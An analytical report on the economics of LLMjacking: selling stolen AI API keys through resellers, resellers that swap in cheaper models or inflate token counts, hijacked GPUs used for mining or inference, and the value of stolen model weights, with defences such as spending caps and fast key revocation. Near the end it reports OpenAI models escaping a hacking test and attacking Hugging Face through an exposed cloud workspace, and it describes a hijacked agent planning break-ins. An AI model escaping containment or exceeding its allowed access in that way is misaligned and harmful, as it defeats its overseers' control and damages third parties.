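Jet Night, which offers an unlimited plan for $60, is the best-documented mixer because Google and Mandiant described it in a report published on 2 November 2026. About 500,000 calls cost one victim nearly $1 million in under eight hours, or about $2 per call.

Jet Night's average of $2 a request is high. At $10 per million tokens, $2 would pay for 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words. People rarely type that much, but a coding agent, a program that carries out software tasks by itself, may resend a large part of the project to the model at every step. The transfer stations that Unit 42 describes can make tens of millions of calls a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in charges, which is only about a cent a call. The number of calls in an incident is therefore a poor guide to the money involved. CrowdStrike's 200,000 requests would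 have cost $2,000 at a cent each and $400,000 at Jet Night's average.

If customers paid for the $1 million of use by the token, a seller's income would depend on the discount:

| Discount | Customers pay | $60 subscriptions needed to raise the same sum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | about 8,330 |
| 90% | $100,000 | about 1,670 |
| 97% | $30,000 | 500 |

The mixer and the supplier of the key share this money, but nobody outside the trade knows how they divide it. If the supplier got 55%, as thieves did from the stolen-card shop in the previous section, a key that cost its owner $1 million would earn the supplier $55,000 at a 90% discount and $16,500 at a 97% discount.

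An unlimited subscription probably brings in much less. If 1,670 subscribers had made all the calls in those eight hours, each would have used about $600 worth of access, which is implausible for someone typing questions but possible for someone running several coding agents at once. If they did the same on 20 days a month, they would use $20 million of stolen access and pay $100,000 for it, an effective discount of 99.5%. Jet Night must have had lighter users, or many more of them. Otherwise it would have needed to find a million-dollar key every working day. Under a flat fee, heavier use forces the mixer to steal more access without bringing in more money.

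### What holds the price down

Buyers mostly pay less than the legitimate price because the service may stop without warning, as Jet Night's outages show. Victims cancel their stolen keys, and AI companies look for and block accounts that appear to serve many people. If a buyer would pay $200 for a month of reliable access but expects to lose a week of it, the access is worth at most about $150 to them. It is worth less to people who need it for paid work, because an outage during a job costs them more than the value of the lost days.

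Sellers who promise a free replacement can charge more, but buyers depend on the seller to keep that promise. *Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", and found that individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of them. Four had closed by the time the paper was finished, and customers of a closed reseller have nobody to ask for a replacement.

Free credits limit what a mixer will pay for stolen keys. If opening a fake account costs $5 and yields $100 of use, the reseller gets each dollar of use for five cents, and has little reason to pay more than $500 for a stolen key that will probably deliver $10,000 of use before its owner cancels it. A key that large may be worth somewhat more, because it saves opening a hundred accounts. If AI companies made their free offers harder to abuse, stolen keys would become more valuable.

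Buyers also can't be sure which model they are getting, because they see only the advertised name and the answers. In late 2025, *Real Money, Fake Models* tested eight models from each of three resellers, out of the 17 it covered. The researchers sent a fixed set of questions and compared the style of the answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers did not match the advertised model. At two of the three resellers, the model sold as GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's best, most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model that costs very little to run. One of the two charged the full official price of GPT-5.

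Fingerprinting can be wrong, and the researchers treat a match as supporting evidence rather than proof. But in tests on services whose real model they knew, the method wrongly flagged an honest one only 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm, far fewer than the eleven that were flagged.

A reseller can supply the model it advertises and still deliver worse answers than the official service. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering, which saves money on every request.

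A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found similar problems in 20 other services reselling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Ten were cheaper than the official service, and ten charged the same or more. The researchers asked each reseller 25 questions, five times each, that the genuine models nearly always answer correctly and cheaper models often miss. Seven of the ten cheaper resellers gave answers that differed noticeably from the official ones, compared with two of the other ten. The worst reseller, which claimed to sell Claude Opus 5, got 41% right, while the official service got everything right. It was almost as far behind when the researchers tested it again about two weeks later.

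The evidence is mixed on whether a low price signals a fake. With only 20 resellers, a gap as wide as seven against two would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and *Real Money, Fake Models* found no relation between a reseller's price and the quality of its answers. A buyer can't rely on a high price for protection. Neither study shows how often criminal mixers cheat, because neither was designed to find sellers of stolen keys. Wu and colleagues left out services that accept only cryptocurrency, which probably excluded many of the worst.

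A seller who cheats carefully can also escape detection. When Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of Astra's responses with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative, their test detected the substitution in only 4% of simulations. A seller who did this would get more use out of each stolen key and receive few complaints.

Some resellers may overcharge by inflating the token count instead. Five of the 20 reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for an identical request. At one of the five, the researchers could check the account balance and found that customers paid for the extra tokens. At an official price of $5 per million tokens, a 1,000-token question costs half a cent. A reseller that offers a 50% discount but adds 4,200 tokens to the count would charge 1.3 cents, more than two and a half times the official price.

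Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. If buyers would pay $60 for the real model and $10 for an imitation, and half the sellers supply the imitation, a buyer who can't tell the two apart will offer about $35. Sellers of the real model who need more than that drop out, the share of imitations rises, and the price falls again. *Real Money, Fake Models* describes the reseller market in these terms. Free and paid websites that test resellers have begun to appear, and they could help sellers of the real model charge more.

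Privacy risks further reduce what some customers will pay. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) notes that the operator of such a service can read every prompt. Unit 42 warns that transfer stations may search their customers' sessions for sensitive material to use against them later. This may not matter to a student, but a company with confidential code would be taking a serious risk to save a few hundred dollars.

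These drawbacks do not deter every buyer. Okta thinks it highly probable that the customers of the services it studied include people in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access. *Real Money, Fake Models* found that the 17 resellers it studied were mentioned in 187 research papers, most by authors in places where official access is restricted. For these buyers the alternative is a weaker model or none, so they may accept prices and service that an American customer would refuse. Some may want to use the answers to train a model of their own, which is called distillation.

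### Spending caps and fast revocation

A thief who sells access through a stolen key can earn no more than the buyers can charge to the account before somebody stops them. The account's owner can reduce that amount by setting a spending limit or by cancelling the key sooner.

*A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* (Maruccia) describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. By their account, a thief used their Google key to run up $82,000 in two days in February 2026, and Google had not agreed to reduce the bill. At a 90% discount, a mixer could have sold that use for $8,200. With a hard cap of $500 a month, more than twice their normal spending, the developers would have lost at most $500 and the mixer could have earned at most $50, so little that few thieves would bother to sell such a key on its own.

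Many accounts have no spending cap because cutting off a customer at a fixed sum may stop the customer's own product from working. Many providers instead let charges accumulate and bill at the end of the period. Unit 42 recommends limits that also alert the owner when usage departs from its normal level, but an alert only helps if someone sees it promptly. A cap protects better against a stolen key than against a stolen cloud account, because a thief who has taken over an administrator's account can remove the limits and switch off the alerts.

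Cancelling a stolen key quickly makes a large difference when the thief spends fast. The victim in the Jet Night case lost about $2,000 a minute on average. If the victim had cancelled the key after ten minutes, the bill would have been about $20,000 instead of nearly $1 million. A seller offering that access at 90% off would have had about $2,000 to share with the supplier.

METR (2026) describes a much slower theft that lasted three weeks. In March 2026, someone stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and used credits worth about $600,000, or $29,000 a day. An AI company had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the theft, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on that type of key. The staff were also used to very large swings in usage and odd error messages from their own experiments.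 If they had noticed after one day, a thief selling the access at 90% off would have earned less than $3,000, rather than $60,000.

Widespread caps would probably change which keys thieves look for. If no single key can yield more than a few hundred dollars, a mixer needs thousands of them, and only a thief who has automated the work can supply that many cheaply. Some thieves have already automated it. Biometric Update reports that Google found an attacker's server holding more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services, with a dashboard for sorting and checking them. Thieves may also learn to use each key slowly. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig says that an attacker who doesn't use an extremely large number of tokens might "fly under the radar".

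Other measures make a stolen key hard to sell, however quickly the thief acts. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which makes login software, recommends replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire quickly. A credential that lasts an hour is nearly worthless to a mixer unless the thief can keep obtaining new ones. Kirk suggests restricting each key to a list of approved internet addresses. A mixer's gateway runs on machines outside the victim's network, so the AI company would reject its requests even if the key had no spending cap. To use a restricted key, the thief would have to send requests through the victim's computers.

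## Using hijacked computing power

A thief who controls a victim's GPUs doesn't have to find customers for them. The machines can do work that the thief would otherwise have paid for, and the money saved is the use value, U in the earlier formula. For computing power:

U = N × s × H × c

- N is the number of GPUs the attacker holds.
- s is the share of the time that the attacker can actually use them, from 0 to 1.
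- H is the holding time in hours.
- c is the price per GPU-hour (one GPU running for one hour) that the attacker would otherwise pay.

### Sixty-four GPUs for three days

Suppose an attacker can use 64 GPUs continuously for 72 hours, a total of 4,608 GPU-hours. Nebius, which rents out GPUs, announced higher prices from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. An H100, an older Nvidia chip that many AI companies still use, now costs $4.50 an hour there. An attacker who would otherwise have rented H100s from Nebius therefore saves $20,736.

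The estimated value of the theft changes considerably under other reasonable prices. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news item on figures from the price tracker Silicon Data, put the market rate for an H100 near $3 an hour in August, which would make the same theft worth about $13,800. If the stolen chips were B200s, a newer and faster type, Nebius's price of $8.50 an hour would make it worth $39,168.

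A GPU paid for at any of these prices is better than a stolen one, which the thief may lose at any moment. Cloud companies sell a closer equivalent, often called a spot machine, which costs less because the provider can take it back at short notice. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a call-centre consultancy that rented a server with four H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. The server cost $18.37 an hour on ordinary terms and $9.19 on interruptible terms, or about $2.30 per GPU.

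| Comparison price | Per GPU-hour | 4,608 GPU-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, on demand | $8.50 | $39,168 | Asianet Newsable |
| H200, on demand | $4.59 | about $21,200 | Tom's Hardware |
| H100, on demand | $4.50 | $20,736 | Asianet Newsable |
| H100, market rate in August | about $3 | about $13,800 | *Какая амортизация GPU?* |
| H200, interruptible | $2.30 | about $10,600 | Tom's Hardware |

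The interruptible price is probably the fairest for most thefts. It still assumes the attacker can use the GPUs all the time, which would require an owner who neither needs nor checks them. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may use less of their capacity. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes a mining program, installed on a decoy AI server, that capped its use at half of the processor's capacity. At half use, the $10,600 falls to $5,300.

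Three days is also a guess. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports two cases that the security company Wiz traced in detail. Both involved stolen API keys rather than GPUs, but they suggest how long heavy use can last. Someone tested each key within half an hour of its theft. Heavy use of one key began on the fourth day and lasted 30 hours, until the company fixed the problem. Heavy use of the other began after a week and lasted 13 hours. At Nebius's price, using 64 hijacked H100s would save an attacker $8,640 over 30 hours or $3,744 over 13 hours.

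The value of stolen computing power can change with rental prices. H100s rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026, and 4,608 GPU-hours were worth roughly 50% more by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports later figures showing rents rising across Nvidia's range, even for the six-year-old A100. Computer hardware normally gets cheaper with age, so a thief would expect a hijacked server to be worth less each year.

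### When the saving is real

The formula measures the attacker's savings only if the attacker would otherwise have paid for the computing power. A student who would have rented one H100 for a weekend for $216 still saves only $216 by hijacking 64 of them and keeping them all in use. The student may value what the other 63 GPUs produce, but at less than the cost of renting them.

Google's threat analysts describe the price of AI models and computing as a major obstacle for attackers, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. Infor.pl reports that Google's Jamie Collier told the Warsaw briefing criminals increasingly think it unfair to pay for AI computing when a victim could pay instead. Neither account shows how much computing these criminals would have bought with their own money.

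Attackers may also be able to buy access to a model by the token for less than it would cost to rent GPUs. The call-centre consultancy wanted its four H200s to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model. DeepSeek sells access to that model by the token, and the same day's work would have cost $184 to $223, compared with $441 for the server. Hijacking 64 H200s (16 such servers) for three days would therefore save an attacker about $8,800 to $10,700 on this kind of work, rather than the $21,200 it would cost to rent them.

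The alternative may even be free. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) cites a count of 175,000 servers in 130 countries that run Ollama and accept connections from anyone on the internet. An attacker who needs only occasional answers from a modest model can switch to another server when one disappears, so c is close to zero and no single server is worth much. But few of these servers are likely to have dozens of data-centre GPUs, so an attacker with a large job has fewer free options.

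The victim's bill is a poor measure of what stolen computing power is worth to the attacker, because cloud companies charge very different prices for the same chip. JDN's *Cloud orienté IA* compared providers and listed an H100 at $1.79 an hour from Sesterce, a small French company, and about $12.30 on Microsoft's cloud. These prices are now out of date, but at those rates, an attacker who used 4,608 GPU-hours on a Microsoft customer's account would have cost that customer nearly $57,000 and saved at most the $8,200 that Sesterce would have charged.

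Some attackers deliberately run up a victim's AI charges to cause financial harm. CrowdStrike calls this "cost harvesting", Shivam reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. If the attacker throws away the answers, the stolen computing power has a use value of zero to them, however large the bill.

### Mining cryptocurrency

Attackers can use hijacked computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which makes money without their having to find a customer. The computer performs repetitive calculations that help secure the cryptocurrency's records, and the system rewards the miner with coins. Mining is an obvious first use for a newly hacked server because it works on almost any machine and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim. In the second half of 2025, Google saw attackers installing miners about 48 hours after a software flaw became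 public, according to Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* (2026).

Cryptojacking, or mining cryptocurrency on hijacked computers, earns attackers little. In 2022, Sysdig estimated that cryptojackers cost their victims about $53 for every $1 they mined. At that ratio, an attacker who ran up a bill of $20,736 would mine $391 in coins, or about 8.5 cents per GPU-hour.

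That ratio is now only of historical interest, because coin prices, cloud prices and GPU mining have all changed. Ethereum, the most popular coin among GPU miners, abandoned mining in September 2022, which removed their largest source of mining income.

Mining income per GPU-hour can't stay above the rental price for long. If an H100 that rents for $3 an hour could mine more than $3 of coins in that time, people would rent H100s to mine with. The reward per machine falls as more machines compete for the same coins, so the profit would soon disappear. Mining income today is probably far below the rental price, since demand for AI has pushed rents up without making coins easier to mine.

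Many of the miners found on AI servers do not use the GPUs. Criminals commonly install XMRig, a free program, to mine Monero, a coin designed to suit ordinary processors. The miner that Akamai caught was XMRig mining Monero. An attacker who mines this way earns about as much from a server with eight expensive GPUs as from a similar server with none.

Attackers have also installed miners on whole AI clusters, groups of linked machines that work on the same jobs. The best-known case is ShadowRay, a campaign that the security company Oligo described in 2024. The attackers took over clusters running Ray, a free program that spreads AI work across many computers. A second campaign in 2025 turned more Ray clusters, some of them with data-centre GPUs, into a mining botnet. Others would have paid several dollars per GPU-hour to rent these machines, but the attackers used them for mining, one of the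 least profitable jobs available. Mining may still have made sense for attackers with no AI work of their own and no buyers for the computing power.

The agent that Symantec's decoy captured in the summer of 2026 would have divided the work more efficiently. Its operators called its independent mode "Skynet" and gave it about 74 tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, a hijacked AI model would plan the attack, while the tools would scan, break in and mine on other victims' machines. Help Net Security reports that a day after the agent's instructions arrived, a different address sent the decoy a script for installing XMRig, apparently written for camera servers. It makes sense to plan on the AI server and mine elsewhere, because a camera server can't run a capable model.

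Mining has the advantage that it can continue for a long time without drawing attention. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google contrasts mining's "gradual resource consumption" with the sudden charges that LLMjacking causes. Google still expects criminals to move from mining to LLMjacking.

### Running models

Inference suits hijacked machines because it consists of many short, separate jobs. A model usually answers a question in seconds or minutes. If the owner shuts the machine down halfway through, the attacker loses one answer and can send the question to another machine. Even an AI agent that works for hours can resume after an interruption, because its progress is mostly text, which the attacker can save elsewhere and give to a new copy of the model.

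Loading the model is the main delay, and it takes the same time however long the attacker holds the machine. The consultancy needed five attempts to get DeepSeek's model running stably, at 10 to 15 minutes each. An attacker who holds a machine for only an hour and spends 15 minutes loading the model loses a quarter of that hour. Over 72 hours, the same 15 minutes hardly matter. The provider took back the consultancy's interruptible server within minutes of the last test, after the results were complete.

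The clearest case of attackers running their own models on victims' machines involves espionage. In September 2026, Google's threat analysts reported that suspected members of UNC6508, a group they link to China, had put open-weight models in cloud environments they had already broken into. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America since at least 2023. In earlier intrusions, some of its access went undetected for more than a year (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*).

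Long access can matter more than a large number of GPUs. Hypothetically, an attacker who could use eight H100s half the time for a year would get about 35,000 GPU-hours, worth $158,000 at Nebius's price. That is nearly eight times as many GPU-hours as 64 GPUs provide in three days. But a spy who can read a laboratory's e-mail for a year may not be able to run a large model there for that long, because the model uses far more of the victim's resources. Research organisations are good targets because they already run large, irregular computing jobs, so one more may not attract attention.

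Cloud companies set a quota on how many GPUs each account can rent. An ordinary business's quota may be small or zero, so an attacker who takes over its account may have no GPUs to use. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an April 2026 case in which an intruder switched on the victim's AI services, set up tools for reaching models, and requested a higher GPU quota. ITmedia adds that the request was for Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs and that the intruder ran several large machines, each with 48 virtual processors, at the victim's expense.

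A successful request of this kind increases N, but it also leaves a record that the cloud company and the account's owner can both see. The intruder may have thought the risk worth taking because the victim's computers offered access to data as well as free processing. The same intruder set up a system that searched the victim's data and passed relevant passages to a model. By doing this inside the victim's cloud, an attacker can sort through a large collection of documents without first copying it all out.

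The Fireworks AI case is harder to interpret. Fireworks runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 business customers, so its machines would attract anyone who wanted free inference. On 23 October 2026, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted some of its development machines. The next day, the intruder ran what the company called "an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact" (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

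"Workload" can mean any job that a computer runs. The company's wording suggests that this one helped the intruder reach customers' data, and it could have been a program for copying files. Fireworks did connect its two October breaches with the wider wave of LLMjacking. It linked the first to a known criminal group but did not say who was behind the second, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Russian business magazine Инк reports that Fireworks noticed the suspicious activity on the day it happened. If the intruder had taken 64 H100s only for their computing power and lost them after 24 hours, they would have saved at most $6,912, and the customer data was probably worth much more.

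### Training large models

Training a large model is the most expensive use of GPUs, but a thief with 64 GPUs would need to keep them for between three and a half and fourteen months to train a model with 100 billion weights. JDN cites an estimate that training a model of that size takes 500 to 1,000 GPUs between two and four weeks. That is 168,000 to 672,000 GPU-hours, or $756,000 to $3 million at $4.50 each, and the leading models need far more.

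More GPUs would shorten the job only if they could exchange data quickly. In a common arrangement, each group of GPUs processes different examples and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results before starting the next step, and they repeat this many thousands of times. At two bytes per weight, the changes to a model with 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second data-centre link can transfer them in four seconds, while a one-gigabit internet connection needs about 27 minutes. GPUs hijacked from a dozen victims would therefore spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each group work alone for longer between exchanges, but a thief who did this would still have to keep replacing machines as victims recovered them.

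The length of a training run is a problem even inside a single large cluster. If the owner has a 5% chance of discovering the intruder each day, the thief has a 49% chance of lasting two weeks and a 24% chance of lasting four. Someone running inference would keep every answer received before being discovered, but a half-trained model may be nearly useless. The thief could save the training progress at intervals and continue elsewhere, as legitimate developers do when a machine fails. But for a model of this size, each saved copy can exceed a terabyte, and regularly sending that much data out of the victim's network is hard to hide.

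Victims also have several ways to notice. At $4.50 an hour each, 500 GPUs add $54,000 a day to a cloud bill. If the victim owns the machines, the hijacked GPUs draw several hundred kilowatts, and legitimate users' jobs get stuck in a queue.

Smaller training jobs are more practical. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished open-weight model with a small set of new examples, can take a few hours on one server. A criminal could use it to make a model better at writing fraudulent messages in a particular language, for instance. Renting the computing power for such a job might cost less than $200, so the thief would not save much by stealing it.

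### What attackers gain besides money

Saving money can't be the only reason to steal computing power for a job that costs so little. The Symantec agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps. Suppose a similar agent resends 35,000 tokens of instructions at every step and writes 300 tokens in reply. At off-peak prices, all 100,000 steps would cost about $30 if DeepSeek's service recognised the repeated text and charged less for it. Without that discount, they would cost about $540. The real cost would be higher because the text grows as the agent works, but a criminal who expected to break into many companies could easily afford it.

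Such a criminal would have more trouble keeping the account open, because AI companies look for misuse and close the accounts responsible. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google disabled the assets of two groups that had used its Gemini models to research people they planned to target. Symantec's researchers list anonymity and avoiding bans as benefits of using a stranger's model, in addition to the free computing.

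A stolen API key provides only part of this protection. The requests still go to the AI company, which can read them and block the key, though the account it investigates will belong to the victim. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a victim's machines sends nothing to an AI company. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that UNC6508's suspected use of open-weight models kept its requests away from commercial services' monitoring. Google's report adds that the group is still learning to set up AI tools and run open models itself, according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off*. If the group does work for a government, it could presumably afford to rent a few GPUs, so secrecy may have mattered more to it than saving money.

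An attacker could also avoid an AI company's monitoring by renting a server and running an open-weight model on it. Stealing the computing power would further hide the attacker's identity, since a rental company may keep payment records and login addresses. The rental option is a reason to credit theft only with this extra secrecy, not with the whole benefit of running a private model.

Attackers can also use hijacked machines to disguise their attacks. In one case from Google's September report, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud and used AI agents there to steal thousands of login credentials in less than six hours. The traffic came from the victim's own internet addresses, so it looked legitimate. Criminals were already renting hacked PCs for this purpose in 2011, long before they had any use for the processors.

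The same advantage appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's own models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On the way, they reached a customer's isolated workspace on Modal, a cloud platform, and launched attacks from it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the customer had left the workspace open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal says its own platform was not compromised. Hugging Face described the workspace as a base for controlling the campaign and sending out its traffic, and the workspace's processing power seems to have mattered much less.

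Anonymity is hard to price, but it enters the earlier formula through J, the expected punishment. Suppose an attacker thinks arrest would cost the equivalent of $200,000, and that using a victim's machines lowers the chance of arrest from 2% to 0.5%. J falls from $4,000 to $1,000, so the anonymity is worth $3,000. Including that $3,000 in U as well would count it twice. The benefit may also be smaller than this, because breaking into the machines is another crime and creates new evidence.

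Some attackers can't buy what they want at the normal price because of a ban or an export rule. For them, c is the price of whatever they can get instead, such as a smuggled chip, a middleman's service or a weaker model. A ban doesn't necessarily make the price far higher. The United States stopped sales of the H100 to China in 2022, but in October 2026 a buyer in Beijing was offering 88,000 yuan a month per H100 machine, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *SMM Computing Power Midday Review*. With eight GPUs in each machine, that is about 15 yuan, or a little over $2, per GPU-hour.

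This is less than half of Nebius's price, but the comparison overstates the gap because monthly leases normally cost less per hour than on-demand rental. It is also only an offer. Still, it suggests that a Chinese company that only needs H100s has little reason to steal them. Restrictions on newer chips could make those more valuable to steal, especially for a company that needs thousands of them in one place. But such a company probably wants to train a large model, and stolen machines are worst at that job.

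## What stolen weights are worth to someone who runs them

The use value of stolen weights is the advantage they give the thief over the best alternative to stealing them. Most thieves would otherwise have bought access, downloaded an open-weight model, or used distillation to train a model of their own on a better one's answers. Hardly any would have paid the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a large model, though a company that can't get enough GPUs to train one might steal one and avoid that bill.

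### Why training cost is the wrong price

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to price a stolen model. The researchers examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that contained AI models, for tasks such as recognising faces or reading identity cards. In 41% of those apps, the model files had no protection. The researchers estimated that a thief who took one would save $772,040 in development costs: $9,000 for labelling 750,000 training images, $725,000 for employing five engineers for a year, and $38,040 for storage and computing.

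An app maker could also license such a model. Sun and colleagues report that Face++, a Chinese supplier, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence covering any number of devices. A thief who would otherwise have bought the licence saves that fee, but at $50,000 a year the savings would take more than 15 years to reach $772,040. The maker of a small app would save even less, since a licence for up to 10,000 devices cost $10,000. Some developers were apparently avoiding the fee already, as the researchers found 60 cases of different apps sharing one licence, including one licence that appeared in 12 apps.

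These models were tiny, mostly a few megabytes or less, and ran on the customers' phones, so the thief paid nothing to run them. A leading language model costs far more to train and needs a lot of expensive hardware to run.

Most figures for the cost of training such models are estimates. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs a research centre at the American policy institute RAND, puts the cost at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting much of the cost of staff and infrastructure. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings by Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends. The 2026 figure includes answering customers' questions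 and running experiments, so the cost of training any one model can't be worked out from it.

A more expensive training run doesn't necessarily make the weights more useful to a thief. If a developer spends twice as much on training but charges customers the same price per token, a thief who would otherwise have been a customer saves no more by stealing them.

### When running stolen weights pays

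For a thief who needs answers of a certain quality and could get them elsewhere, the use value is:

U = Q × T × (b − s) − F

- Q is the number of tokens the thief uses each month, in millions.
- T is the number of months for which the thief uses the model.
- b is what a million tokens would cost from the best alternative.
- s is what it costs the thief to produce a million tokens with the stolen model.
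- F is the cost of setting it up: engineers, software and testing.

Suppose a company uses 10 billion tokens a month and would otherwise pay the developer $10 per million, or $100,000 a month. If it can run the stolen model for $3 per million, it spends $30,000 and saves $70,000. With set-up costs of $200,000, it breaks even after just under three months. By the end of six months, it is $220,000 ahead.

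The same six months look very different if the company had another plan. Running the stolen model costs it $380,000 in every case, including set-up:

| What the company would otherwise have done | Cost over six months | Use value of the stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Train an equal model for $300 million and run it | just over $300 million | almost $300 million |
| Pay the developer $10 per million tokens | $600,000 | $220,000 |
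| Run a good enough open-weight model at $1 per million | $60,000 | −$320,000 |

A company in the last row would be better off downloading the free model than running the stolen one. The stolen weights would be worth close to their training cost only to a company in the first row, and very few organisations could afford to be in that position.

The saving also depends on volume. At one billion tokens a month, it falls to $7,000, and the company would need more than two years to recover its $200,000, by which time it could probably buy something better for less.

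### The hardware a large model needs

A running cost of $3 per million tokens is realistic only for someone with enough work to keep the GPUs busy. The whole model has to be loaded into GPU memory before it can answer any questions, and the thief pays for all the GPUs even when they are idle.

Engineers call each weight a parameter and commonly store it in one or two bytes. A model with a trillion parameters therefore takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, or 2,000 gigabytes at two. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them at one byte per parameter and 25 at two. Cloud companies usually rent these GPUs in servers of eight, which rounds the numbers up. At the $4.50 an hour that Nebius charges for each H100, a month's rental comes to:

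| Bytes per parameter | Size of the files | Fewest H100s | In servers of eight | Rent for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 GB | 13 | 16 | about $52,600 |
| Two | 2,000 GB | 25 | 32 | about $105,100 |

The spare memory holds the text the GPUs are working on, which takes up a lot of room when many people use the model at once.

At one byte per parameter, our hypothetical company would pay $52,600 a month rather than $30,000, or $5.26 per million tokens, provided that 16 GPUs could process about 3,800 tokens a second. Its monthly saving would drop to about $47,400, and it would need more than four months to recover the set-up cost. A company with only one billion tokens a month to process would pay the same rent, more than five times the developer's price. At these prices, running the stolen model costs less than paying the developer only above about 5.3 billion tokens a month.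 The developer doesn't have this problem because its customers share the GPUs.

A thief could reduce the cost by saving up work and renting the servers for only a few days a month. They could also round every parameter to half a byte, which would fit the model into a single server of eight H100s but lower its quality somewhat. But some models are larger. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. Even at one byte each, its parameters would need 35 H100s, so a thief would have to rent five servers.

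The thief also needs people who know how to run such a model. Nevo notes that the weights do not always reveal the model's exact architecture, or how the numbers fit together. He considers this a minor obstacle compared with producing the weights.

### Does heavy inference make weights less valuable?

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that stolen weights could become less valuable as developers use more computing power for inference. Some models now reason at length before they answer, so a developer can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer instead of training a bigger one. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference often helps about as much as three to ten times as much computing power in the main stage of training.

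Ord considers a case in which the computing used to train leading models stops growing at about the level of GPT-4, while the inference spent on each task rises a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says has been falling about fourfold a year as chips and methods improve. Starting from Nevo's figure of $78 million, that cost would be less than $5 million after two years. The thief would also have to pay for a hundred times as much inference on each task. Anyone who used the model on the scale of a leading AI company would spend much more on running it than the original training had cost.

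Nevo took a different view in his interview, a few months before reasoning models arrived. He said that once a thief has the weights, inference usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, which he called negligible compared with the cost of development. Half a cent per 1,000 tokens is $5 per million, close to the $5.26 calculated above.

The two views are compatible because they apply to thieves who use the model in different amounts. At $5 per million tokens, running costs reach $78 million after 15.6 trillion tokens. Our company, at 10 billion tokens a month, would take 130 years to reach that total, while a business serving a trillion tokens a day would take 16 days. Nevo mainly worries about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible, which may take very few tokens. Even if reasoning raises the cost of each task from one cent to one dollar, a thousand tasks still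 cost only $1,000.

Ord's point applies to a thief who wants to offer the stolen model to the public. The Insider reports that Moonshot, which didn't have to steal Kimi K3's weights, suspended new registrations within days of the model's launch because it had run short of computing power. A thief who wanted to compete with the leading AI companies would face the same shortage, however good the stolen model was.

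Both compare running costs with training costs, but a thief who would otherwise have paid for access should compare running costs with the price of that access. Heavy inference can then make the weights more valuable. A task that uses 2,000 tokens costs two cents to buy at $10 per million tokens and 0.6 cents to run at $3 per million, so running the stolen model saves 1.4 cents. If the same task uses 200,000 tokens, the saving is $1.40. The heavier use also makes it easier to keep 16 GPUs busy. Reasoning reduces the use value only if the thief can't afford the extra inference, or if developers sell it at close to cost.

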